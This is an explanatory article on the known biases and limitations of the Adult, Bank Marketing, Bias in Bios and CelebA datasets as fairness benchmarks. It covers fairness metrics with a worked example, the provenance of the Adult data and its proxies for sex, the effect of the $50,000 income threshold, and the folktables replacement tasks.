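# Known biases and limitations of the Adult, Bank Marketing, Bias in Bios and CelebA datasets as fairness benchmarks

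## What are these four datasets, and what does a fairness benchmark measure?

Adult, Bank Marketing, Bias in Bios and CelebA are public datasets that machine-learning researchers use to test methods for making classifiers fairer. A classifier is a program that learns from past examples to sort new cases into categories, such as people with incomes above or below a certain line. To check whether it treats groups of people alike, a researcher needs a label and a sensitive attribute for every case. The label is the value the classifier has to predict. The sensitive attribute, also called a "protected attribute" in some papers, is a characteristic such as sex, race or age that defines the groups.

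Each row of Adult describes one American who answered a 1994 census survey, and the task is to predict whether that person's income exceeded $50,000 a year. *Adult* (1996) has 48,842 rows and is hosted by the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a free online archive at the University of California, Irvine. The usual sensitive attributes are sex and race.

Each row of Bank Marketing describes a client whom a Portuguese bank phoned to sell a term deposit, and the task is to predict whether the client signed up. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bank Marketing* (2012) has 45,211 rows, and most fairness papers use age as the sensitive attribute.

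Bias in Bios consists of 397,340 short English biographies from the web. A classifier uses the text of each biography to predict which of 28 occupations the person has. The sensitive attribute is gender, which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) inferred from the pronouns in each biography.

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. In *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2015) gave each photograph 40 yes-or-no labels. Fairness researchers pick one of these labels to predict, often blond hair or smiling, and use gender as the sensitive attribute.

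### How a comparison runs

A benchmark is a shared task for comparing methods. In a fairness benchmark, researchers set aside part of the data for testing and train an ordinary classifier on the rest. They measure the classifier's accuracy on the test data and how much its results there differ between groups. They then apply a fairness method, a procedure that changes the training data, the training process or the predictions to reduce that difference, and measure both again. Results from a single split of the data can mislead, so careful researchers repeat the experiment with different splits. *FairRF* (d'Aloisio and Moussa, 2026) compares a new method with 26 alternatives in 11 scenarios, each combining a dataset with one or more sensitive attributes, and repeats every experiment 20 times with a fresh split.

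Fairness benchmarks usually show a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) compares models that make predictions on a new table of data without retraining. Across 120 tasks from US census surveys, one leading model with no fairness method averaged 77.0% accuracy, and the rate at which it gave people a positive prediction differed between groups by 12.1 percentage points. The paper's own model has a setting for how much weight fairness gets in training. At a low setting, it reached 72.9% accuracy with a difference of 7.7 points, and at the highest setting, 68.8% with a difference of 5.9 points. None of these results beats another on both measures. Researchers use the term Pareto front for the set of results that no other result beats on both.

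The choice of baseline matters because the fairer model was also lightweight, so fairness does not explain all of the lost accuracy. When Kenfack and colleagues trained the same small model without the fairness components, it was about as accurate as the low-setting version but had larger gaps between groups.

### The metrics, with one worked example

Suppose a classifier labels 100 men and 100 women as positive or negative, where positive means, for example, earning over $50,000. Of the men, 30 are actually positive; the classifier identifies 24 of them and wrongly labels 6 other men positive. Of the women, 10 are actually positive; it identifies 6 of them and wrongly labels 4 other women positive.

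| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive (base rate) | 30% | 10% |
| True positives | 24 | 6 |
| False negatives (missed) | 6 | 4 |
| False positives (wrongly selected) | 6 | 4 |
| True negatives | 64 | 86 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 92% |
| Share with a positive prediction | 30% | 10% |
| True positive rate | 24/30 = 80% | 6/10 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 6/70 = 8.6% | 4/90 = 4.4% |

Write $Y$ for the true label, $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction and $A$ for the sensitive attribute, here $m$ or $w$. The base rate of a group is the share whose true label is positive, $P(Y=1 \mid A=a)$. The demographic parity difference compares how often each group receives a positive prediction:

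$$\text{DP} = |P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=m) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=w)| = |0.30 - 0.10| = 0.20$$

The true positive rate (TPR) gap makes the same comparison among people who are truly positive:

$$\text{TPR gap} = |P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=m) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=w)| = |0.80 - 0.60| = 0.20$$

Equal opportunity requires this gap to be zero. Both measures come to 20 points, yet accuracy is higher for women because 90 of the 100 women are truly negative. A classifier that rejected every woman would still be right 90% of the time.

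The two 20-point gaps measure different things. A perfect classifier would select the 30 men and 10 women who qualify. Its TPR gap would be zero, but its demographic parity difference would still be 20 points because the base rates differ by that much. When base rates differ, a classifier can reach demographic parity only if some of its predictions differ from the labels. Whether that is a flaw depends on how much one trusts the labels.

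Equalized odds asks for more than equal opportunity: both the true positive rates and the false positive rates must match. Papers turn this into a single number in different ways. Kenfack and colleagues take the larger of the two gaps:

$$\text{EOdds} = \max(|\text{TPR}_m - \text{TPR}_w|,\ |\text{FPR}_m - \text{FPR}_w|)$$

That gives 20 points in the example, since the false positive gap is 4.1. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averages the two gaps, which gives 12.1 points, while *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) adds them, which gives 24.1. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) averages the signed differences before taking the absolute value, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. If men had a true positive rate 20 points higher and women had a false positive rate 20 points higher,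 this formula would return zero, while Li, Zhang and colleagues' would return 20. The abbreviation "EOD" also stands for equalized odds difference in Kenfack and colleagues' paper but equal opportunity difference in the other two, so comparing figures across papers requires checking the formula each one uses.

Worst-group accuracy, common in work on images, is the lowest accuracy among groups defined by both label and sensitive attribute. In the example, accuracy is 80% for truly positive men, 91.4% for truly negative men, 60% for truly positive women and 95.6% for truly negative women. Worst-group accuracy is 60%, compared with 90% for the classifier as a whole.

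Bias in Bios needs an adaptation, because its label has 28 values. De-Arteaga and colleagues compute a separate gap for each occupation $y$:

$$\text{Gap}_{\text{female},y} = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Y=y, \text{female}) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Y=y, \text{male})$$

They keep the sign, so a negative value means that the classifier recognises women in that occupation less often than men.

A weakness of all the gap measures is that they record the difference between groups but not how high or low each group's rate is. If the classifier in the example became stricter with men and found only 18 of the 30, the TPR gap would vanish, but no woman would be better off. Philosophers and computer scientists call this levelling down. Chen and colleagues tested for it in eight fairness methods on tabular data, including Adult and Bank Marketing, and found something closer to a transfer from the advantaged group to the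 disadvantaged one. Depending on the method, the true positive rate of the disadvantaged group rose by a large margin in 21.9% to 87.5% of tasks, and that of the advantaged group fell by a large margin in 25.0% to 62.5%.

### Three kinds of fairness method

Deleting the sensitive attribute often fails to hide it, because other features, called proxies, can reveal it. Le Quy and colleagues give the example of zip code, which can reveal race. They add that removing everything correlated with the attribute may leave too little to predict from. Researchers have therefore devised other interventions, which they sort by the stage at which each one acts. The definitions below follow *Where to Intervene* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026).

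Pre-processing changes the training data. The best-known example is reweighing, which gives some rows more influence than others. In the worked example, 40 of the 200 people are truly positive, so we would expect 20 positive women if sex and label were unrelated. There are only 10, so each gets a weight of 2, while each of the 30 positive men gets a weight of 2/3. The negative rows get smaller corrections. Learned fair representations (LFR) goes further and replaces each person's features with a description in terms of a few prototypes, chosen so that the groups match each prototype at similar rates.

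In-processing methods change how a model is trained. Let $L(h)$ be the prediction error of a classifier $h$ and $\Delta(h)$ its unfairness on some metric. One version minimises $L(h)$ subject to $\Delta(h) \le \tau$, where $\tau$ is the most disparity the developer will tolerate. Another minimises $L(h) + \lambda\,\Omega(h)$, where $\Omega(h)$ is a penalty for unfairness and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The reductions method, Exponentiated Gradient (ExpGrad), handles the first version by training an ordinary classifier repeatedly on reweighted data and then mixing the results at random. Kenfack and colleagues point out that, because of this mixing, the method fares much worse when judged on how well it ranks people by score than when judged on how many decisions it gets right.

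Post-processing changes a trained model's predictions without changing the model. One such method, threshold adjustment, gives each group its own cut-off score. Suppose that a lower cut-off for women finds 8 of the 10 positives instead of 6, but wrongly selects 9 women instead of 4. The TPR gap falls to zero and the demographic parity difference shrinks to 13 points, but accuracy for women drops from 92% to 89%. The method takes little compute, but it requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, which the law or the available records may not allow.

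### How these datasets became standard

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) provides the best count of how often fairness research uses each dataset. It covers 558 articles published between 2014 and June 2021 at seven major conferences and a range of workshops. Adult appeared in 118 of them, about one in five. Bank Marketing appeared in 19 and CelebA in 16, which is more than most of the 226 datasets counted. Over 100 appeared only once, and only nine appeared in at least ten articles. Bias in Bios, released in 2019, was not among those nine, and the tenth most used dataset appeared in seven articles, so Bias in Bios appeared in at most seven.

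How often these datasets are used varies by research field. In *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) reviewed 95 studies that treat fairness as a property of software, last updating their search in September 2025. About half of the studies (48) used Adult and 27 used Bank Marketing, a far larger share than in the machine-learning conferences.

Only Bias in Bios began as a study of bias. The makers of Adult wanted a general test bed for learning algorithms, and CelebA came out of work on recognising facial features. Such data attracted fairness researchers partly because they were convenient. Adult and Bank Marketing are free to download, small enough for any computer, and already include age, sex or race. Fabris and colleagues see similar merits in the most popular datasets, which come from real human processes, record sensitive attributes, and have base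 rates that differ between groups, so there is a disparity to reduce. They add that Adult probably owes its position to a few influential early papers. Every new author then had an incentive to use it too, because reviewers knew it and could see that nobody had invented the data to suit the method. That is a sensible reason for an individual researcher to choose Adult, but weak evidence that the data suit the research question.

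Researchers have kept using these datasets through several changes in the technology they test. Chen and colleagues used both Adult and Bank Marketing in 2025, as did d'Aloisio and Moussa in 2026. The same year, Li and colleagues used Adult and two other datasets to compare eight traditional fairness methods with eight that rely on prompting a large language model, and found that the traditional methods did better on both fairness and accuracy. Angelozzi and Arcolezi used Adult to test whether fairness methods still work on artificial data generated to protect privacy. Kenfack and colleagues built most of their tests from newer census surveys, then used Adult and CelebA to check whether the results carried over.

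Papers that use the same dataset name do not always use the same data. Adult has 48,842 rows in Li and colleagues' paper, 47,621 in Angelozzi and Arcolezi's, and 45,222 in Chen and colleagues'. Chen and colleagues also use 30,488 rows of Bank Marketing, while the repository lists 45,211. Researchers drop incomplete records, choose among several released files, and define groups in their own way. For example, d'Aloisio and Moussa divide the bank's clients into young and old at age 25. These choices can change how fairness methods rank.

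## What does Adult record, and how are sex and race tied to income in it?

Adult comes from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 US households that the government uses to measure unemployment. A yearly supplement collects further information, including income. Fabris and colleagues report in their datasheet for Adult that the March 1994 round reached more than 70,000 households in nearly 2,000 counties, with 2,500 extra housing units to make data on the Hispanic population more reliable. Interviewers questioned people in person or by phone.

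Barry Becker, of the computer company Silicon Graphics, extracted the rows that became Adult. He kept people older than 16 who had an adjusted gross income above $100, worked at least one hour a week and had a survey weight above 1. Becker and a colleague, Ronny Kohavi, donated the rows to the UCI repository in spring 1996. The original notes, which are reproduced in University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, list the error rates of 16 learning algorithms, from 14.05% to 21.42%. A program that predicted that nobody had an income above $50,000 would be wrong for 23.93% of the people in Adult.

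### How researchers found the source

The notes gave the source only as the "1994 Census database", which could mean any of several Census Bureau products. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced it to the 1994 supplement, starting from the documentation of a related dataset that Kohavi had also helped create. The supplement has more than 400 variables, and Adult's documentation does not list which of them the dataset uses.

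They therefore matched the columns one at a time. For each column in Adult, they searched the survey for candidate variables and translated the survey's codes into Adult's by hand. They then looked for the survey record closest to each row of Adult, comparing the candidate together with all the variables they had already matched, so the test became stricter with each column. They accepted a candidate only if every row had an exact counterpart.

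Thirteen of the 15 columns (14 features and the label) matched the survey. An appendix to *Retiring Adult* describes the two exceptions. Country of birth matched only after the researchers recoded Russia and Guyana as "unknown", and they could not discover why this was necessary. The survey weight never matched exactly. When the researchers applied Becker's other conditions to the survey, they got 49,531 rows, 689 more than Adult has, probably because they could not apply the condition on the weight. Their version contains each person's income in dollars, so its users can change the $50,000 cut-off.

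### The features

Six of Adult's 14 features are numeric: age, weekly working hours, capital gains, capital losses, a code for education and the survey weight. The other eight are categorical: type of employer, education, occupation, marital status, relationship to others in the household, race, sex and native country. The education code repeats the education category as a rank from 1 to 16. Capital gains are zero for 92% of people and capital losses for 95%. A few people have "never worked" as their type of employer, even though the dataset is limited to people who work at least an hour a week.

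The most confusing variable is "fnlwgt", a survey weight of the kind statisticians use to turn a sample into estimates for the whole population. Hugging Face's *Adult Census Income Dataset*, a copy of the data with some of the original notes, explains that the Census Bureau adjusted the weights to match separate population estimates by state, by Hispanic origin, age and sex, and by race, age and sex. People with similar demographics should therefore have similar weights, but only within one state, and Adult does not include the state. The weights add up to about 9.3 billion, so they cannot be counts of the people each row represents. Fabris and colleagues call the variable's precise meaning unclear, and Le Quy and colleagues follow earlier papers in dropping it. Percentages calculated without weights describe the rows in Adult rather than the American workforce of 1994.

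### Whose income is it?

Adult's label came from adjusted gross income and not from total personal income, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for a related dataset, *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000), though papers usually describe the label as a person's own income. Adjusted gross income is income from taxable sources minus certain items, such as alimony and some retirement contributions. Interviewers did not ask for it. According to IPUMS CPS, a service that distributes the survey's records to researchers, the Census Bureau estimated adjusted gross income and capital gains and losses with a model that simulates tax returns. Fabris and colleagues describe Adult's attributes as self-reported, but these figures were not.

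A tax return can also cover a couple. According to IPUMS CPS's *UH_AGI_A1*, the entry for adjusted gross income from 1992 to 2010, the value comes from the head of the tax filing unit. The version of the Census Bureau's model introduced in 2004 groups household members into filing units, then calculates adjusted gross income within each unit (Census Bureau, 2022). If the 1994 model worked similarly, a married man's label may reflect his wife's earnings as well as his own.

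This could explain why Adult has 19,716 husbands but only 2,331 wives. Fewer wives than husbands had paid work in 1994, but the ratio was nowhere near eight to one. If the Bureau entered a couple's income under one spouse, usually the husband, the other would have had no adjusted gross income, and Becker's $100 condition would have excluded them. The documentation does not confirm that the Bureau did this, but if it did, Adult has twice as many men as women partly because of how couples file taxes.

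### Group sizes and base rates

The table below covers all 48,842 rows. Its base rates for men, women, white people and non-white people match those in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026).

| Group | Rows | Share of rows | Above $50,000 (base rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 32,650 | 66.8% | 30.4% |
| Women | 16,192 | 33.2% | 10.9% |
| White | 41,762 | 85.5% | 25.4% |
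| All non-white | 7,080 | 14.5% | 15.3% |
| Black | 4,685 | 9.6% | 12.1% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,519 | 3.1% | 26.9% |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 470 | 1.0% | 11.7% |
| Other | 406 | 0.8% | 12.3% |

In Adult, the share of women who earn more than $50,000 is 36% of the share of men who do, and the non-white share is 60% of the white share. US regulators use a rule of thumb that a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. A classifier that predicted every label in Adult correctly would fail that test on both sex and race.

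Fabris and colleagues write that a classifier that rejected everyone would be 93% accurate for Black people, but the base rate in the table implies 88%. The lower figure fits Ding and colleagues' finding that $50,000 was at the 88th percentile of Black incomes.

Most papers reduce race to white and non-white because the smaller groups have few rows. Le Quy and colleagues did so in 2021, and Barach, *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) and *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) still do. The non-white category combines Black people, whose base rate is less than half the white rate, with Asian people and Pacific Islanders, whose rate is slightly higher than the white rate. A fairness method could therefore narrow the gap between white and non-white people by giving more positive predictions to Asian people while doing nothing for Black people.

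The categories are also dated. Respondents chose their own race from a fixed list that put Asian people and Pacific Islanders in one category. Adult has no column for Hispanic origin, even though the survey recorded it and the Census Bureau had enlarged the sample to study it.

Researchers have no standard way to group people by age in Adult. Le Quy and colleagues compare people aged 25 to 60 with everyone younger or older, which puts 20-year-olds and 70-year-olds in the same group. Barach splits the data at age 40, as US age discrimination law does, so a 45-year-old is in the advantaged group in one paper and the disadvantaged group in the other.

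Group sizes also depend on which rows a paper includes. Le Quy and colleagues calculate the ratio of men to women from the full dataset, but the percentages for race (86% white) and age (77.5% aged 25 to 60) from the 45,222 rows with no missing values.

### Why deleting the sex column does not hide sex

If a developer deletes the sex column before training a classifier, the "relationship" column still reveals the sex of 45% of the people in Adult, because it labels them as husbands or wives. If the developer deletes that column too, sex can still often be guessed from "marital-status". That column does not distinguish husbands from wives, but husbands are so much more common that guessing every married person living with a spouse is a man would be right nearly nine times out of ten.

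A classifier has good reason to use these columns, because they are closely tied to the label. These are the figures for the 32,561 rows that the UCI Machine Learning Repository provides for training:

| Relationship | Rows | Above $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | 13,193 | 44.9% |
| Wife | 1,568 | 47.5% |
| Not in a family | 8,305 | 10.3% |
| Unmarried | 3,446 | 6.3% |
| Other relative | 981 | 3.8% |
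| Own child | 5,068 | 1.3% |

Wives are slightly more likely than husbands to earn more than $50,000. Among everyone else, about 9% of men and 5% of women do. The overall gap between men and women is much larger because 61% of the men are husbands, while only 15% of the women are wives. If 61% of the women were wives, and the rates for wives and other women stayed the same, about 31% of women would earn more than $50,000, the same share as men.

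The sex gap in Adult is therefore a poor measure of unequal pay, and a classifier can reproduce most of it from marriage alone, without being given anyone's sex. This doesn't show that men and women earned the same in 1994, because the few wives who passed Becker's conditions may be unusual, and a label based on tax returns may combine two incomes.

Other features also carry some information about sex and race. Barach's method flags decisions that change when the sensitive attributes and their close proxies are set to the advantaged group's values. It treats education, working hours and type of employer as legitimate qualifications. Correcting the flagged decisions brought selection rates much closer together, but not to the 80% threshold, because those qualifications were themselves correlated with the sensitive attributes.

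### What a Bayesian network adds

Le Quy and colleagues used a Bayesian network to map how Adult's features depend on one another. This is a diagram with a node for each attribute and arrows between attributes that are directly related. It breaks the joint probability of all the attributes into smaller pieces:

$$P(X_1, X_2, \ldots, X_d) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} P(X_i \mid X_{pa_i})$$

Here $X_{pa_i}$ denotes the "parents" of attribute $X_i$, the attributes with arrows pointing to it. If education were the only parent of income, knowing a person's sex would not help predict their income once their education was known. An algorithm searches for the diagram that makes the data most probable, with a penalty for complexity.

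In the network for Adult, education has a direct link to income, and sex has direct links to education and working hours. Many arrows start from age and relationship. Le Quy and colleagues treat any path from a sensitive attribute to the label, direct or indirect, as a sign that the dataset is biased with respect to that attribute. They also find at least five times as many men as women among highly educated people with high incomes. That ratio is little evidence of education's role, however, because men outnumber women 5.6 to 1 among all high earners in Adult.

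The network is of limited use for studying proxies because the researchers simplified the data to keep the search manageable. They reduced relationship to "married" and "other", which removed the distinction between husbands and wives, the clearest clue to a person's sex. They also required that no arrows lead out of income, so the direction of the arrows into it is an assumption.

The diagram's arrow from sex to race shows only that the two attributes are statistically related in this dataset. That isn't enough to support their suggestion that making a classifier fair by sex would also make it fair by race, though they cite an earlier study in support. Women and Black people are different groups, so reducing the disparity for one can leave the disparity for the other in place.

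*Causal Humility* (2026) applied several algorithms for inferring causes to Adult and looked for paths from race, sex, age and marital status to income. An explanation found with one algorithm could be missing or unresolved with another.

### Errors in the data

About 7.4% of the rows (3,620) have missing values, all in type of employer, occupation or native country. Many researchers delete these rows, which raises the share of people earning more than $50,000 from 23.93% to 24.78%. Those figures imply that only about 13% of the deleted people earned more than $50,000, so the deletion mostly removes people with lower incomes. Other researchers delete fewer rows. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* uses 46,033 rows, which matches the number of people with a recorded occupation.

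The financial figures contain other errors. People tend to under-report income in household surveys, a known concern at the Census Bureau. The Bureau also capped capital gains at $99,999 to make wealthy respondents harder to identify. Duplicates are a minor problem. YData's *Dataset statistics*, an automatic profile of the training file, lists only 24. Relatives could be a bigger problem. Fabris and colleagues note that some people in Adult belong to the same household, but the dataset does not show which ones, so a random split can put one member of a family in the training data and another in the test data.

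### A good survey with a doubtful task

Adult still comes from a better source than many machine-learning datasets. The Census Bureau chose addresses at random within a carefully designed sample, trained and paid its interviewers, and documented its variables. People took part voluntarily and knew that the government would use their answers for statistics, although nobody told them that their answers would be used in Adult. Ding and colleagues contrast this with datasets that researchers gathered haphazardly, sometimes without people's consent, and for this reason built their replacements for Adult from Census Bureau data.

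Fabris and colleagues call Adult's prediction task contrived, since predicting income from a person's social and economic circumstances has little obvious use. Fairness metrics were designed largely for decisions such as hiring and lending, where a positive prediction brings a benefit. Barach uses Adult to test an audit of hiring software and counts an income above $50,000 as a decision to advance a job applicant, although no employer made such a decision about the people in the dataset. Their incomes reflect many things that Adult does not directly record, such as discrimination, inherited wealth and unequal access to education.

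## How much do results on Adult depend on the $50,000 threshold?

Adult's label records whether a person's income was above $50,000, which was high in 1994, when the median was $26,000. According to *Retiring Adult*, $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of income overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women.

### Why accuracy is highest for the disadvantaged groups

Adult's training file contains 10,771 women, of whom 1,179 have incomes above $50,000, according to *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (2021). A program that always predicted an income of $50,000 or less would be right for 89% of the women but only 70% of the men.

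Ding and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on Adult that was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% accurate for women. They call the higher accuracy for these groups unusual, because models often perform worse for historically disadvantaged groups. Judged by accuracy alone, the model might even seem to favour women and Black people.

The advantage disappears once we account for how easy each group is to predict. In the table below, the second column follows from the base rates in Adult, and the last column shows how many of that simple program's errors the logistic regression avoids.

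| Group | Accuracy of always predicting "no" | Accuracy of logistic regression | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76.1% | 85% | about 37% |
| Women | 89.1% | 92.7% | about 33% |
| Black people | 87.9% | 91.4% | about 29% |

Accuracy can be high even when true positive rates are low. Ding and colleagues trained a gradient-boosted model, which combines a series of small decision trees, on their reconstruction of Adult. It was 86.4% accurate, but among people with incomes above $50,000, it correctly identified only 58.0% of white people and 46.5% of Black people. Missing so many Black high earners hardly affects the model's accuracy for Black people overall, because so few of them have incomes above $50,000.

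### Moving the cut-off

The reconstruction records incomes in dollars, so Ding and colleagues could keep the same people and change the label. They tried cut-offs from $6,000 to $70,000. For each, they trained a gradient-boosted model on 32,094 people, tested it on 13,755 others, and measured its accuracy and the demographic parity difference and TPR gap between men and women.

They then applied one fairness method of each kind to the model (LFR, ExpGrad and threshold adjustment), aiming for demographic parity. They repeated this for equal opportunity without LFR, which is not designed for that goal.

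Even without any fairness method, accuracy and both gaps varied substantially with the threshold. Ding and colleagues conclude that the $50,000 threshold often understates the disparities. Part of the reason is that the share of people who get a positive prediction limits how large the demographic parity difference can be. Suppose that a classifier gives a positive prediction to as many people as have a positive label, and that all of them are men. In Adult, the difference would be 36 percentage points. With a threshold at the median income, half of all people would get a positive prediction, and the difference could reach 75 points.

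Achieving either demographic parity or equal opportunity also reduced accuracy significantly more at thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000. A researcher who tests a method only on Adult may therefore conclude that fairness requires little loss of accuracy, when the small loss is partly a result of the $50,000 threshold.

When ExpGrad enforced demographic parity, the violation of equal opportunity grew steadily as the cut-off rose. The two criteria can conflict, as in the worked example from the first section, where 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women are truly positive. A classifier can achieve demographic parity by selecting 20 people from each group, but it will then select at most 67% of the positive men, while it could select every positive woman.

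At high thresholds, so few people had positive labels that the confidence intervals for the TPR gap became very wide, and Ding and colleagues could no longer meaningfully compare the methods on equal opportunity. Even at $50,000, a test set of 13,755 people contains only about 500 women and 160 Black people with incomes above the threshold.

The experiment may exaggerate the contrast between cut-offs because the researchers chose the settings for the gradient-boosted model and for LFR using results at $50,000, then kept them for every other cut-off. Some of the extra loss of accuracy near $25,000 could come from settings that did not suit the new task. This would not explain the changes in the gaps that follow directly from the base rates.

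*Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) later supported the main finding. It mainly studied how anonymising data affects fairness, but it also tested income cut-offs at nine evenly spaced percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. Disparities between groups peaked when the cut-off was near the middle, and were lower below the 30th percentile or above the 70th. Adult's $50,000 cut-off is at the 76th percentile, in the range where disparities look small.

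Arcolezi and colleagues advise researchers to try several cut-offs and to avoid the median, because it tends to produce the largest disparities. Trying several cut-offs is sound advice, but avoiding the median is harder to defend for a benchmark. An extreme cut-off can shrink the measured gap just by leaving fewer people on one side of the line, and a method that works only where the gap was already small has not passed a demanding test.

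### Who is in the data matters too

Researchers who use the same cut-off can still end up with different tasks if they include different people. *Smallset Timelines* (2022) shows this with 2015 survey data from California, Connecticut and Utah. In California, 43.8% of women had incomes above a $36,000 cut-off when the data included only people who worked and had an income above $100. Without those two conditions, the share was 29.4%.

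They then trained a logistic regression under four combinations of cut-off and conditions. The demographic parity difference between men and women changed significantly between combinations in California, but not in the other two states. In Utah, the TPR gap at $50,000 differed noticeably from the other three, while in Connecticut the gap varied little. No simple correction would therefore convert a result from one version of the task to another.

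### The replacement tasks

Ding and colleagues wanted researchers to rely less on Adult, so they released folktables, a software package that builds prediction tasks from the American Community Survey (ACS). The Census Bureau sends this survey to about 3.5 million households a year, and US law requires them to answer. The package uses the Bureau's published sample of individual responses and includes five ready-made tasks. The table gives their size and the accuracy of three predictors on national data for 2018.

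| Task | What a model predicts | Rows | Most common answer | Logistic regression | Gradient-boosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance, among people under 65 with low incomes | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 75.6% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address a year earlier, among young adults | 620,937 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
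| ACSEmployment | Having a job | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 74.3% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | A commute of more than 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.0% |

These row counts come from a January 2022 revision. The conference version of *Retiring Adult* lists 1,599,229 rows for ACSIncome and smaller numbers for three other tasks, but reports the same accuracies. The experiments used at most 100,000 rows per state, which may explain the difference.

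Each task has 255 datasets, one for each year from 2014 to 2018 in each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico. The tasks also differ in difficulty. On ACSMobility, the best model is only two points more accurate than always predicting the same answer, so a fairness method has little accuracy to lose.

ACSIncome, the intended replacement for Adult, has 34 times as many rows and similar inclusion criteria. It also avoids two of Adult's problems. Its label comes from each person's own total income, not from a simulated tax return, and its relationship column has a single code for "husband or wife", so the column doesn't reveal a married person's sex as directly as Adult's does. Other features, such as the more than 500 occupations, may still reveal sex.

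Ding and colleagues kept $50,000 as the default threshold in ACSIncome so that the dataset could replace Adult. The threshold is at the 76th percentile of income in Adult but only at about the 63rd in the 2018 ACSIncome data, where 63.1% of people earn $50,000 or less. This shift alone could cause results on the two datasets to differ.

Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, distributes a copy of the 2018 *ACSIncome* data that gives income as a number, so users can choose their own cut-off. Kenfack and colleagues kept $50,000 in 2026, while Angelozzi and Arcolezi used the median, which they put at $38,000. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) uses $56,000 and also calls it the median, but it cannot be the median of the 2018 national data, in which most people had incomes of $50,000 or less.

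Another option is to use no threshold. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) uses 207,019 Californian records from folktables to predict the logarithm of income, then compares the distribution of predictions between racial groups. This avoids an arbitrary threshold, but it cannot test methods that work only on yes-or-no decisions, which include most of the methods researchers test on Adult.

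Adult is still used alongside its replacement, the folktables data. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark for fairness and uncertainty, describes folktables as the improved version of Adult but also includes Adult so that readers can compare results with earlier work.

### Results differ from state to state

For each state, Ding and colleagues trained a gradient-boosted model on ACSIncome and applied the same three fairness methods, this time to reduce the demographic parity difference between white and Black people. LFR lowered the difference by about 10 points in some states and hardly at all in others. Threshold adjustment lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by nearly 5 in others, so a researcher's conclusions about either method could depend on which state the data came from.

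*Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023), by different researchers, reports similar values for Alabama before any fairness method is applied. The demographic parity difference between white and Black people is 19 points, and the TPR gap is the same size.

Results also depend on whether a developer trains one model for the whole country or one for each state. The table shows the combined national results for both approaches.

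| Method | National model: accuracy | National model: parity difference | State models: accuracy | State models: parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| LFR | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Threshold adjustment | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

State models were about a percentage point more accurate in every row. Threshold adjustment almost eliminated the difference between groups either way. However, individual states can still have differences when the national difference is zero, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out.

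Ding and colleagues also took models trained in California, Texas, Indiana or New York and tested them in the 49 other states. Accuracy and the demographic parity difference could rise or fall, with no obvious pattern. Cut-off scores adjusted to produce parity in one state could fail to produce it in another.

Two later papers help to explain why. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) applies a statistical test to the same kind of data and finds that states differ mainly in their features, such as people's ages, jobs and education. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) adds that the link between features and income can differ too. In that paper, a model was trained on 103,021 people in New York and tested on 4,899 in South Dakota, using a technique that predicts a set of possible answers meant to include the right one 80% of the time. The sets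 included the right answer less often than that, and correcting for the difference in features raised the rate but not to 80%.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, approach the problem through the racial mix of each state. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the shares of two groups that receive a positive prediction, and let $\pi$ be the second group's share of the population. The overall share of positive predictions is then

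$$P(\pi) = r_0 + \pi\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

If a model gives positive predictions to 80% of one racial group and 40% of another, its overall share of positive predictions falls from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from 0% to 100% of the population. The largest possible change equals the demographic parity difference, so a model with no such difference should give the same share of positive predictions whatever the racial mix.

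That holds only if people of the same race are alike in every state, and they are not. Taturyan and colleagues trained models on ACSIncome in California and tested them in 11 other states. With two existing fairness methods, the share of positive predictions fell as the share of white residents rose. Their own method, which also keeps the overall share of positive predictions close to a chosen target, stayed closest to it. Whether this is an improvement depends on the use. The target came from California, and if people in another state earn less, a model that predicts the same share of high earners there will be wrong more often.

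### Results are steadier over time

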